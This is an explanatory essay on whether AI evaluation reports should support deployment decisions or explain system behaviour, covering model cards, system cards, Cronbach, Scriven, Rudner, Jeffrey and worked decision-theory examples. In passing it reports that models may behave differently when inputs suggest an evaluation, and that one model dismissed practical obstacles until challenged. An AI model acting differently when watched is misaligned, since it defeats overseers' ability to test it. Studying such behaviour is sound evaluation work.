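# Whether AI evaluation reports should support deployment decisions or explain how systems behave

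## Evaluation reports and their two purposes

An evaluation report is a document that presents the results of testing an AI system. Developers publish these reports when they release a model, and governments and independent testers also publish them. They range from a page or two to more than 200 pages. The people who write and read them disagree about their purpose. Some want a report to establish whether a system is fit to release or adopt. Others want it to help readers understand how the system behaves and when it fails, and to leave that conclusion to them.

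Testing matters so much because a model's design does not reveal what the model can do. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from this problem. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word of a text. Researchers cannot easily foresee which tasks a model will manage after this training, so they have to test it.

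### What evaluations measure

The most familiar evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems on equal terms. Most benchmarks are used for capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs some kind of task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, lists several other kinds of test. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. In safeguard testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. Human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as an internet search.

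Any of these results can depend on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to get a model's best performance. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak, while tuning prompts heavily can inflate its score. NAAIMES therefore recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and taking the final score from another.

A second worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. A multiple-choice biology exam may measure textbook recall when the tester wanted to know about laboratory skill. Even a sound test can mislead if real use differs from the test, and NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. People also use whole systems, with filters and tools built around the model, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute points out in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed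 to models)?* (2026), so a result for the bare model may not hold for the product.

### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

The model card came first, proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record that anyone releasing a trained model should publish alongside it. (They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so citations often give that year.) They were responding to a practical problem with commercial face recognition systems, which had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. This came to light only after the products were in use, through the people affected by the errors.

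The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, the factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Unlike an ordinary table of scores, the card must break results down by group and by combinations of groups. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its overall error rates lie between 4% and 14%, but the breakdown shows that when the program labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program suits jobs where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, such as picking out fun moments from an album.

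"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven kinds of reader: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations considering the technology, people with some knowledge of machine learning who want to adapt a model, and people whom a model affects. The list covers both purposes, since organisations were to use the card to decide what to adopt, and policymakers were to use it to learn how a system may fail or succeed. The decision to release a model depends on a separate, careful review, and the card accompanies the model after that review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks.

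System cards brought some of that review into the published document. A system card is a developer's longer report on the testing and safeguards of a model as released. These reports have quickly grown longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, gives their length as 6 pages for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's welfare.

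A risk report assesses the overall level of risk, based on evidence and safeguards, and whether that risk is justified. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, whereas its risk reports cover all its models at once and come out on their own schedule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the risk reports also include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks.

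### Two purposes and two decisions

The first purpose is to support a decision, most directly with a verdict on whether a system is good or safe enough for a stated use. The second is to explain the system's behaviour, so that a reader can anticipate what it will do in situations the testers never tried.

One report can try to serve both purposes. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a certain capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. This threshold concerns replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A few pages later, the card also describes how the model behaves. Testers found that it offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then it readily revised the plans.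 Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried the errors forward. These findings would be useful to a biologist with no interest in weapons thresholds. Some people propose serving both kinds of reader with a layered report, which gives a short conclusion first and lets readers go on to the evidence behind it.

"Deployment decision" covers two different choices. A release decision is a developer's choice to make a model available, inside or outside the company. An adoption decision is an organisation's choice to use a model for one of its own tasks. The organisation then becomes a deployer, meaning anyone who puts an AI system to use, whether or not they built the model. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) observed in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that developers and regulators look to evaluations to learn whether a system is safe to deploy,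 while adopters want to know whether it can automate particular tasks. Both groups call what they want "capability evaluations".

Confusing the two purposes can lead readers to use the wrong number. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 30% of attempts. A firm that would run the task once and act on the answer should use the 30% figure, and probably decline to use the model. If the task is harmful, a developer has to consider a malicious user who tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, that user's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Each figure is wrong for the other decision. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to fix the purpose first, since it shapes the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting. The French national institute goes further, advising evaluators to settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change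 the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Comparison, understanding and assurance

Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and sorted the motives behind them into three groups. Comparison means finding the most suitable of several systems, judging whether a system can replace or assist people, or tracking progress across generations of systems. Understanding means finding out why a system behaves as it does, including which input features cause which behaviours. Assurance means determining the conditions under which a system works reliably, or establishing a limit on how badly it can behave.

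They also grouped the papers into six traditions, each with its usual motives.

| Tradition | What testers do | Main motive | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Score systems on the same standard tasks | Comparison | 57% |
| Exploratory | Design tasks to test one hypothesis about a system's behaviour | Understanding | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Estimate an underlying ability from the pattern of responses | Understanding | 12% |
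| "Evals" | Look for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming | Assurance and understanding | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees or limits, with methods from software engineering | Assurance | 8% |
| Real-world impact | Run trials of people working with the system | Comparison | 3% |

The shares are only a rough guide. Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, counted a few twice, and suspect that benchmarking is overrepresented.

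Comparison and assurance mainly serve the first purpose, supporting decisions, while understanding serves the second, explaining how systems behave. An adopter choosing among products needs comparison. A developer or regulator asking whether a release is safe needs assurance, and so does an adopter when mistakes could kill someone. Burden and colleagues contrast the maker of a self-driving car, who needs firm guarantees, with someone deploying a pet photo classifier, who probably needs only a decent benchmark score.

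The two purposes overlap. Nobody can state the conditions under which a system works reliably without knowing something about when it fails, so assurance requires some understanding of how the system behaves. Attacking a system to look for failures is quicker, but as Burden and colleagues stress, finding none, even after weeks, does not show that the system is safe to deploy. The testers may have looked in the wrong places. Burden and colleagues also define AI evaluation as work that informs decisions about use, so by their definition even explanatory evaluations help someone make a decision. The remaining dispute is whether the evaluator or the reader should draw the conclusion.

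### What a score of 83 can tell a reader

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, July 2026 guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, includes an example in which one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, and a rival model answers 87 correctly.

The interval allows for luck in which questions were on the test. The institute describes it as the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with similar questions. Strictly, it is a range of plausible values for the model's underlying success rate, and a repeat could score outside it. The institute gives no interval for the rival, but the Wilson formula, a standard method that reproduces the 74-to-89 range, gives 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap heavily, and the institute concludes that there may be no statistical reason to believe either model is better.

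Overlap is a crude test, since two intervals can overlap a little when the difference is real. It is better to look at the gap itself. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. The 95% interval for the rival's four-point lead then runs from about −6 to +14. If both models answered the same 100 questions, testers can set aside the ones on which the models agreed and look only at the rest. The best case for the rival is that it got everything the first model got, plus four more. Four disagreements all falling the same way is still what four coin tosses produce one time in eight. With separate sets of questions and the same success rates, each model would have to answer about 610 questions before a four-point lead cleared the usual 95% bar.

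A reader who has to choose today can still use these results. If the reader starts with no view either way and treats the two tests as separate, the chance that the rival really is better on questions of this kind is a little under four in five. If the two cost the same, the rival is the better choice. A modest difference in price, or a short trial on the reader's own work, could reasonably reverse that choice.

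The score and its interval don't depend on which 17 questions the model got wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions concern drug doses. One model might miss 3 of those and 14 spread across the other topics, while another misses 15 of the 20 and only 2 of the other 80. Both would score 83, with the same interval of 74% to 89%. A hospital pharmacy should avoid the second model, but an office that never asks about drugs might prefer it because it got 78 of the other 80 questions right.

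A reader needs results by topic, and preferably the wrong answers themselves, to tell these cases apart. NAAIMES says summary statistics are not enough on their own and asks evaluators to keep full logs and read the transcripts, especially those of failed runs. Some failures are misread instructions, formatting errors or subtle refusals. A better prompt can often fix a formatting error, but it is less likely to fix a wrong dose stated with confidence.

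An evaluator needs many more questions to report where a model fails than to report a total. Five right answers out of 20 on doses gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 47%. An evaluator can conclude from this that something is badly wrong with the answers, but can't estimate how badly, because the interval is far too wide. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2018 that confidence intervals matter most when results are split into small groups.

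## The argument over whether an evaluator should give a verdict

The question of whether the evaluator or the reader should draw the conclusion is much older than AI evaluation reports. Education researchers argued about it in the 1960s, when the public funders of large new school courses wanted to know whether the courses worked. In the 1950s, philosophers of science had argued about a more general version, whether a scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses or only reporting how probable they are. People who write about AI evaluation now take similar positions.

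### Judging school courses

Lee Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, started the first argument with an essay in 1963. In its German edition, *Evaluation zur Verbesserung von Curricula*, Cronbach (1972) defined evaluation as collecting and using information to make decisions about a course. Some of these decisions are about what to change in the course, and others are about individual pupils or the quality of a school or teacher. He thought testing specialists' methods, which were built to measure individual pupils precisely, were poorly suited to improving courses.

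Cronbach objected mainly to the total score. A course has many effects, and in a single score, success on one aim can mask failure on another. Anyone who adds up the results also decides how much each aim matters, usually without telling the reader. Educators disagree about how much each aim matters, so Cronbach concluded that they could only use a report that kept the results separate. A pharmacy and an office that both read a score of 83, with no breakdown by topic, have the same problem as those educators.

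Cronbach also doubted the value of comparing courses to see which was better. He compared the evaluator to an engineer with a new car, who should establish how well it performs and how reliable it is rather than whether it is better than a rival make. Average differences between courses were usually small compared with the differences among classes taking the same course. Teachers and pupils knew that they were part of an experiment, so enthusiasm for something new could explain a gain. Developers could also probably reverse the result by working hard on the losing course. Cronbach thought it more useful to learn that the results of programmed instruction (lessons that pupils work through alone in small steps) depend on the teacher's attitude than to learn that it does slightly better or worse than ordinary teaching on average. He thought evaluators did the most good while the developers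 could still change the course.

The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in 1967 with "The Methodology of Evaluation". The German edition, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), separates the roles of evaluation from its goals. An evaluator may have different roles, such as helping a developer revise a course or helping a school decide whether to buy it. But whether the object is a coffee machine or a school course, the goals are always to find out how well it works, whether it works better than the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost. To do so, the evaluator combines the data using weights, and must justify the weights as well as the data and the criteria. This partly answers Cronbach's complaint about total scores, because an evaluator can state the weights and defend them, although readers with other priorities may still reject them.

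Scriven introduced the terms "formative" and "summative" evaluation, which evaluators still use. In formative evaluation, the results stay with the developers, who use them to improve the product. In summative evaluation, the results go to outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether to adopt a finished course. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat the evaluator Bob Stake's analogy that the evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

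Evaluators had been stressing the helpful, formative role partly to reassure teachers who feared being judged. Scriven thought this did too much harm, because it left schools with bad books and incompetent teaching. His best counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary school textbooks from the late 1950s, which schools dropped only after an unfavorable summative evaluation. He also saw value in the dull finding that an expensive textbook is no better than another.

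He thought a project needs both roles, so no one had to choose between them. But he wanted different people to fill them where possible, because evaluators who work closely with developers and come to share their aims can lose their independence. AI developers often ignore this advice when they test a model to improve it and then publish their own report on it for outsiders.

Scriven and Cronbach later disagreed more. According to Clinton and Hattie, one of the "fallacies" Scriven attacked in the 1990s was the belief that evaluators should give clients the facts and let them interpret those facts by their own values. He thought evaluators who did this had done all the work except the evaluation itself. In Global Family Research Project's *Interview with Michael Scriven*, he said an evaluator's job is to determine "the merit, worth, or significance" of a thing and sometimes to find the reasons.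 Cronbach, by contrast, wrote in 1982 that evaluators should not decide on their own whether a programme is worthwhile or what to do about it. He and seven colleagues had called for a thorough reform of the field in *Toward Reform of Program Evaluation*. According to *Ninety-five Theses for Reforming Program Evaluation*, which presents their case, the proper mission of evaluation is to enlighten everyone who takes part in a democratic process, not to make the authorities look more credible.

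The sociologist Carol Weiss also supported Cronbach's side, through her work on how officials use research. In "Research for Policy's Sake" (1977), she argued that they use it less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem, which she called its enlightenment function. Conaway, who has worked on connecting research with policy, thinks this is probably far more common than the use most educators imagine, in which a policymaker reads a report and acts on it.

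Direct use also requires conditions that are often not met. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of another paper by Weiss, describes two. Researchers and policymakers must agree on the goal, and the research must reach the people making the decision. Existing research rarely reaches them, so policymakers may have to commission their own. A developer that orders tests before releasing a model meets both conditions fairly easily, but a firm that finds the same report months later, while choosing software for its own purposes, may meet neither.

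Weiss's argument is a reason to expect less benefit from a verdict, but it does not show that evaluators should withhold one. Officials who use a report only to understand an issue in general terms may well find a clear judgement helpful. Scriven's textbooks also show that a verdict can change what people do.

### Accepting a hypothesis

Cronbach wanted evaluators to keep their own values out of the conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued a decade earlier that scientists cannot do this. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) set out to show that value judgements are part of the scientific method. He set aside some weaker arguments, such as the argument that scientists choose their topics according to their values. Critics could answer that this choice comes before the science starts.

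His argument has three steps. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. People rightly demand a great deal of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

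Ordinary statistics involves the same judgement. Researchers commonly accept a 5% or 1% risk of a certain kind of error, and Rudner pointed out that these levels rest on custom, not firm theory. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He was even more curious whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

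Three years later another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, accepted Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, then a scientist cannot accept it once for everybody, because the seriousness differs from one person to the next. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that tests make it highly probable, though not certain, is free of active virus. This may be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a physician inoculating a child. The hypothesis is the same in both cases and doesn't specify who will get the vaccine.

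Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the vet then has to reject a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey saw two solutions. The scientist can report one probability and let the physician and the vet decide for themselves, or make a separate decision for each of them. The second option allows verdicts, provided each one applies to a stated use.

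This narrows the disagreement with Scriven. His typical reader was a school official choosing a course, and many school officials face similar choices with similar stakes. A racist textbook is a bad choice for all of them, so an evaluator can give them all the same verdict. Jeffrey's objection is strongest when readers have very different things to lose.

### Whether an evaluator can report only a probability

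Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and tried to rebut it. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is p. Accepting this second hypothesis, he argued, also requires a judgement about how serious a mistake would be.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his own view. He also admitted that his view assumed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, that it would be hard to apply even with such a theory, and that it did not look much like real science. Physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He conceded that these problems might defeat his view, but said they could not save the idea that scientists accept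 hypotheses.

Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*, and they have taken the argument well beyond Rudner's examples. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how earlier philosophers separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, hoping to keep values out of justification. Inductive risk is a problem for this plan because it arises in justification itself. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument had faults, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which these scientists have to communicate their results, and another part relies on the difference between private and public decisions.

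The form of a report can force a judgement in AI testing too. Suppose a tester has to rate a risk "low", "moderate" or "high", and thinks it lies near the border between low and moderate. The evidence does not settle which label to use, so the tester has to consider which mistake would be worse. This is the kind of judgement Rudner described.

Such judgements can also affect a plain number. Suppose testers read 200 transcripts and find 4 clear failures and 6 borderline ones. The failure rate is 2% if they leave out the borderline cases and 5% if they include them. Testers who worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm will include them. They can avoid much of the problem by giving both figures and printing the six transcripts, but both figures still depend on which situations they chose to try and when they stopped looking.

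Rudner was therefore right that nobody can write an evaluation report without making value judgements, but that doesn't mean the evaluator should make all of them. The choice about borderline transcripts changes the failure rate by three percentage points, and a reader who sees the transcripts can reverse it. An evaluator who gives only a verdict also decides how much risk is worth taking, and leaves readers without the information they would need to revise that decision.

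### One probability and two deployers

Jeffrey used the example of a skater at a frozen lake to show how a probability leads to a decision. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to be thick enough as too thin. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying off it scores 0, so the skater should try. Jeffrey called the general rule the Bayes criterion: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and choose the action with the highest total.

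The same rule works for an organisation deciding whether to adopt an AI system. Let p be the probability that the system has a serious flaw. Let L be the loss if the organisation adopts a flawed system, and B the benefit if it adopts a sound one. Declining is worth 0. On average, adopting is worth

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is above zero when

p < B / (B + L).

L covers harm to other people only if the organisation chooses to count it.

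Suppose two deployers agree that the probability p of a system being flawed is 0.05, and each would gain 1 if it is sound. The first would lose 10 if it is flawed, perhaps because its staff would catch most errors before they did much damage. It should adopt the system, because p is below its limit of 1/11, or about 0.091. The second would lose 100, so its limit is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and it should decline even though it agrees with the first about the system.

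No single verdict suits both deployers. If the evaluator writes "fit to adopt" and both follow the advice, the second deployer loses 4.05 on average. If the evaluator writes "not fit to adopt", the first gives up an average gain of 0.45. Reporting the 5% lets both choose correctly. Giving two verdicts, which is Jeffrey's second option, does too, but only if the evaluator knows roughly how much each deployer has to lose.

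### What a test is worth to each deployer

Now suppose somebody offers the deployers a test that catches 80% of flawed systems but gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The test would pass 10 of the flawed systems and 855 of the sound ones, and fail the other 40 flawed and 95 sound. The probability of a flaw is therefore 10/865, or 0.0116, after a pass and 40/135, or 0.296, after a fail.

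The first deployer should adopt systems that pass and decline those that fail. Over the 1,000 systems, it would gain 855 from the sound ones that passed and lose 100 from the flawed ones that passed, a net gain of 0.755 per system. Without the test, it would have adopted everything and gained 0.45 per system. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.305 per system for the test. With the test, it avoids 0.4 per system in losses from flawed systems but forgoes 0.095 by turning away sound ones.

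The second deployer should decline whether the result is a pass or a fail, because even after a pass, 0.0116 is above its limit of 0.0099. The test has no value to this deployer because it cannot change the decision.

| | Deployer with L = 10 | Deployer with L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts if p is below | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Average result of adopting untested | +0.45 | −4.05 |
| Choice without the test | Adopt | Decline |
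| Choice after a pass (p = 0.0116) | Adopt | Decline |
| Choice after a fail (p = 0.296) | Decline | Decline |
| Value of the test | 0.305 | 0 |

When B is 1, this test can help any deployer whose loss would be between about 2.4 and 85.5. A deployer with a smaller loss should adopt even if the system fails the test, and one with a larger loss should decline even if it passes. The test is worth most, 0.665, to a deployer with a loss of 19, who would otherwise have no reason to prefer either choice.

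A slightly better test would help the second deployer much more than the first. If the test caught 90% of flaws with the same rate of false alarms, a pass would lower p to 0.0058, and the second deployer could adopt. The better test would be worth 0.355 to each deployer, but the first already gets 0.305 from the old test, so it would gain only 0.05. An evaluator who asked only the first deployer might reasonably decide that the improvement was not worth the extra work.

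In this example, Rudner's answer to Jeffrey matters in practice for the second deployer but not the first. The second deployer should adopt after a pass only if the test catches more than about 83% of flaws. Suppose the testers got their 80% figure by planting flaws in 50 systems and catching 40 of them. The 95% interval for the catch rate then runs from about 67% to 89%, so the second deployer can't tell whether the test is good enough for it. The first deployer should adopt after a pass anywhere in that range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its decision. How carefully the testers need to measure the catch rate therefore depends on what a reader has to lose, much as Rudner argued. If the report includes the figure of 40 out of 50, both deployers can work out whether the measurement is precise enough for their decision.

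### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats adoption as a one-time choice, but in practice the second deployer could order another test. If the two tests miss flaws independently, two passes lower p to 0.0026. Adopting only after two passes would then gain the deployer about 0.57 on average, even though either test alone is worth nothing to it. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because similar tests often miss the same flaws.

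Deployers can also reduce their losses after adopting a system. A deployer that watches for trouble and can switch the system off may cut its loss from 100 to, say, 40. Its limit then rises to 0.024, and one pass on the original test is enough. But the deployer needs to know what kind of trouble to watch for. Neither a verdict nor a value of p contains that information, so in this case an explanation of how the system fails is directly useful for the decision.

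Unforeseen uses are a harder problem. Before estimating p, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a serious flaw, which depends on how the model will be used. Jeffrey noticed a similar difficulty with scientific laws, which matter to so many different choices that it makes no sense to speak of the harm done by wrongly accepting one. General-purpose AI models raise the same difficulty. If an evaluator estimated p for drafting letters, someone who wants to use the model to check engineering drawings cannot reuse the number, though a description of what the model gets wrong, and in what circumstances, may still help. The formula also gives no value to information that leaves the present choice unchanged, so it leaves out most of the benefit that Weiss described.

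Finally, few readers could work out from test scores and transcripts that the chance of a serious flaw is 5%. Evaluators can help by reporting how the test performs. Whatever a reader believed beforehand, a pass on the test in the example multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The reader still has to supply the starting odds, and two deployers with the same losses may start from different ones.

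Some statisticians in Jeffrey's day preferred not to use starting probabilities. Abraham Wald's minimax rule picks the policy with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Suppose the first deployer counts wrongly declining a sound system as a loss of 1. If it adopts only after a pass, it loses 2 on average when the system is flawed, because one flawed system in five passes. If it always declines, it loses at most 1. Always declining has the smallest worst-case loss of the fixed policies open to it, so under the minimax rule it declines whatever the test shows. If the 5% figure is right, it gives up the 0.755 it could have made. Jeffrey thought the rule much too pessimistic for general use. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but he had no account of when.

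But a rough probability is often enough. The first deployer only has to judge whether the chance of a serious flaw is below one in eleven, and it can often do that without knowing whether the figure is 3% or 6%. A small organisation with no technical staff may not manage even this. It would learn more from the judgement of someone who had read the transcripts than from the transcripts themselves, which is a good reason to want a verdict. The evaluator can give one without assuming that every reader has the same things to lose. If the system in the example passes, the verdict could be that it is fit for any use in which the loss from a serious flaw would be less than about 85 times the benefit from a sound system. The evaluator would have to state the starting figure of 5%, since the limit of 85 depends on it. The organisation would still have to estimate its own losses and benefits, but it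 probably knows more about those than the evaluator does.

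## Positions on what AI evaluation reports should do

A report that judges whether a system suits particular uses helps only an organisation that knows how it would use the system and what it would lose if the system failed. Some writers on AI evaluation therefore want every report to start from a particular decision. Others want reports to show in detail where a system succeeds and fails, so that readers can apply the results to decisions the evaluator never considered. A team at Google tried to serve many readers by presenting the same information at several levels of detail. Some people distrust developers' conclusions about their own products and value reports mainly because outsiders can check them.

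### Starting from a decision

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* that whether a model is good enough for real use, or better than an alternative, depends on what it will be used for. They compare this to judging a glass. A parent buying one for a toddler wants it not to break, while someone pouring wine for their boss wants it to impress.

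Researchers mostly test models to find out whether one learning method beats another. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data with the same statistical make-up as the training data, and only 26 gave error bars of any kind. Few showed examples of what the model did or analysed its mistakes. Testing on data similar to the training data is a fair way to compare learning methods, but someone choosing a model for a job can't assume that the data in that job will be similar too.

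According to Hutchinson and colleagues, anyone who treats accuracy on such a test as a sign that a model suits a job makes six assumptions. The first is that only the consequences of using the model matter, and not, for instance, whether the developer had consent to use people's data. The second is that nothing about the setting matters except the inputs and the correct answers. The third is that even the inputs can be ignored when counting errors, so missing a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as missing one who is crossing the road. The other three are that harms and benefits to different people fit on a single scale, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use.

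Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how an organisation could work out, before choosing tests, what it needs to know. A team interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it, and reads the relevant policies and logs. It then turns the interviewees' concerns into named properties and decides what to observe to measure each one. The result is a short document called a Context Brief.

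Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is considering a tool to rank applicants for a safety-critical control room job. The tool includes a chatbot for discussing the applicants. One concern, which the team lists under productivity, is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. Another is that staff in a hurry may simply accept the top-ranked candidates, or that a chatbot's summary may influence how they read an application. The operator therefore needs to know how often staff override the ranking, and whether they read the summary or the application first. A benchmark score for the ranking model measures neither, because both are about staff behaviour. The brief would help the operator decide whether to run a pilot and what to watch during it.

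The rail operator is hypothetical. Holmes and colleagues concede that many organisations lack the expertise or accurate internal documents this process requires. A small organisation that cannot interpret test results would probably struggle to write a Context Brief too.

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), three Microsoft employees, propose a stricter standard in *The Illusion of Evaluation* for products that use AI agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools. They want evaluators to keep a record that ties one version of a product, and one limited claim about it, to one decision. They reject any universal passing score because different decisions need different evidence. For example, a single confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Choosing between two versions of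 a product requires matched tests of both, and the results might show which version is better without showing that either is fit to release.

Each record ends with a recommended action, the limits of what the evidence establishes, and the changes that would call for a new review. Evaluators may also conclude that they have too little evidence. Palia and colleagues worry that the record could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling it in rather than for reasoning well, and they say studies have not yet shown whether it improves decisions.

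The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the decisions that readers of its evaluation report face. It can write a record for its own release decision, but a rail operator, a hospital and a law firm would each need a different one. Holmes and colleagues can reply that each adopter should do this work itself. That is reasonable for the parts that depend on the adopter's staff and procedures. But adopters also need detailed information about the model, and a report that covers only what mattered to the developer's release won't contain much of it.

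### Showing where a system fails

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, argues that readers understand AI systems poorly because evaluators report overall scores and rarely release results for individual test items. It calls on evaluators to publish more detailed results, including those for individual items.

Their main example is the kind of failure that prompted the first model cards. A system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If someone retested it on only light-skinned faces, its score would rise sharply, although the system would be no better at classifying faces.

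The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simplified test that contains only those two groups. If darker-skinned women make up a share w of the test, the accuracy is

1 − 0.345w − 0.008(1 − w).

The system scores 99.2% on a test with no darker-skinned women, about 90% if they make up 27% of the test, 82% if they make up half, and 65.5% if the test includes nobody else. The test designer can therefore get almost any score in that range by changing the proportion of darker-skinned women in the test.

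A company that knows what share of its customers belongs to each group can put those shares and the two error rates into the same formula to get a score for its own purposes, provided the error rates in the test hold for its own cameras and lighting. This is the best argument for detailed reporting, because one set of results can inform many adoption decisions, including ones the evaluator doesn't know about.

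Overall scores also hide judgements about importance, which was Cronbach's complaint about school tests. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives a task about sports as much weight in its overall score as one about cause and effect. In breast cancer screening, one AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists, but the individual cases would give it a good reason to use both.

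Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by any feature likely to affect performance, designing tests that vary those features systematically, and releasing each test item's description and result. They admit that labelling items takes a lot of work and that small subgroups can produce misleading patterns by chance. Researchers also have selfish reasons to hold results back, such as fear that someone will find flaws in their system. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at top AI conferences reported their results in full.

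These recommendations are closer to decision-first reporting than they look. Burnell and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to understand AI systems partly so that they can decide where the systems are safe to use. Hutchinson and colleagues tell evaluators to resist a single score even when it would make a decision maker's job easier. Both groups think results have to be connected to a use, but Hutchinson and colleagues expect the evaluator to make the connection beforehand, while Burnell and colleagues let readers make it afterwards.

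### What individual test items can and cannot reveal

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions, argues for releasing models' results on individual questions. The researchers built an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. In one analysis, they grouped 1,000 questions from a test of basic deduction by how models' results on them varied together. For example, a model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. All the questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another, although questions that require the same kind of reasoning should not divide neatly by answer. Models' scores apparently depended partly on which animals they tended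 to name, which nobody could have discovered from the total scores.

Some critics object that once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean little. The Johns Hopkins team replies that developers can also use a public list to filter the questions out of their training data, and that evaluators could withhold some questions or release them after a delay. Publishing the responses should add little work, since they already exist when a score is computed. Progress since 2023 has still been limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a project to put many benchmarks on one scale, had to use average scores because item-level results were unavailable for many of them.

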